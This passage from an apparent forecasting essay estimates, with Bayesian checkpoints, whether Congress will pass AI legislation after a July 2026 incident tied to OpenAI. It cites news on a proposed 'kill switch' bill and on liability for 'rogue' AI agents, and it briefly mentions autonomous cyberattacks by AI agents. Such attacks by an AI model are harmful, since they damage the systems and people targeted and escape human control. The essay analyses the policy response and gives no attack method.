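| Six months | One chamber has passed a bill, or leaders have attached it to one that must pass | A rises to 50%, result 21% |
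| Six months | There is no statute and no other news | A falls to 12%, result 5% |
| Two years | There is still no statute | The forecast has failed, though about one statute in ten comes later |
| Two years | Congress has passed a statute | Result rises to 43% |
| Two years | The statute is in force, firms have paid to comply, and some of them profit from it | E rises to 75%, result 64% |
| Two years | Detailed rules are late, or the compliance date is years away | E falls to 33%, result 28% |

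The 12% figure is based on the nine statutes that passed within two years of an incident. Five of them took longer than about six months. If A starts at 20% and six months go by without a statute, the chance that one is still coming falls to (0.20 × 5/9) / (0.20 × 5/9 + 0.80), or about 12%.

For agency rules and executive orders, a forecaster can check after one month whether an official has used an existing power, as the TSA did within three weeks of the pipeline attack. A change of party in the White House or Congress is a reason to use a yearly risk of about 10% for any adopted rule over the next two years.

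The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 can serve as a test case. It passed the one-month checks because OpenAI accepted responsibility and a bipartisan bill drew on an older proposal. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that two days after OpenAI's admission, House members also unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

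By September the signals were mixed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. On the same day, Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley then planned legislation to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, against the position of much of his party.

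No statute had passed by early December, nearly five months after the disclosure. Two of the nine statutes had passed within that time, so an A of 30% falls only to 25%, and the result to about 11%. That may be generous, because the incident injured nobody. If a law does pass, it may also be hard to tell what prompted it. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites reports that three senators were negotiating a safety bill largely because of Jacob Coxon's resignation. The six-month check falls in mid-January 2027, just after the old bills expire and a new Congress takes office. A bill's reintroduction with sponsors from both parties will therefore be more informative than the lack of a vote.
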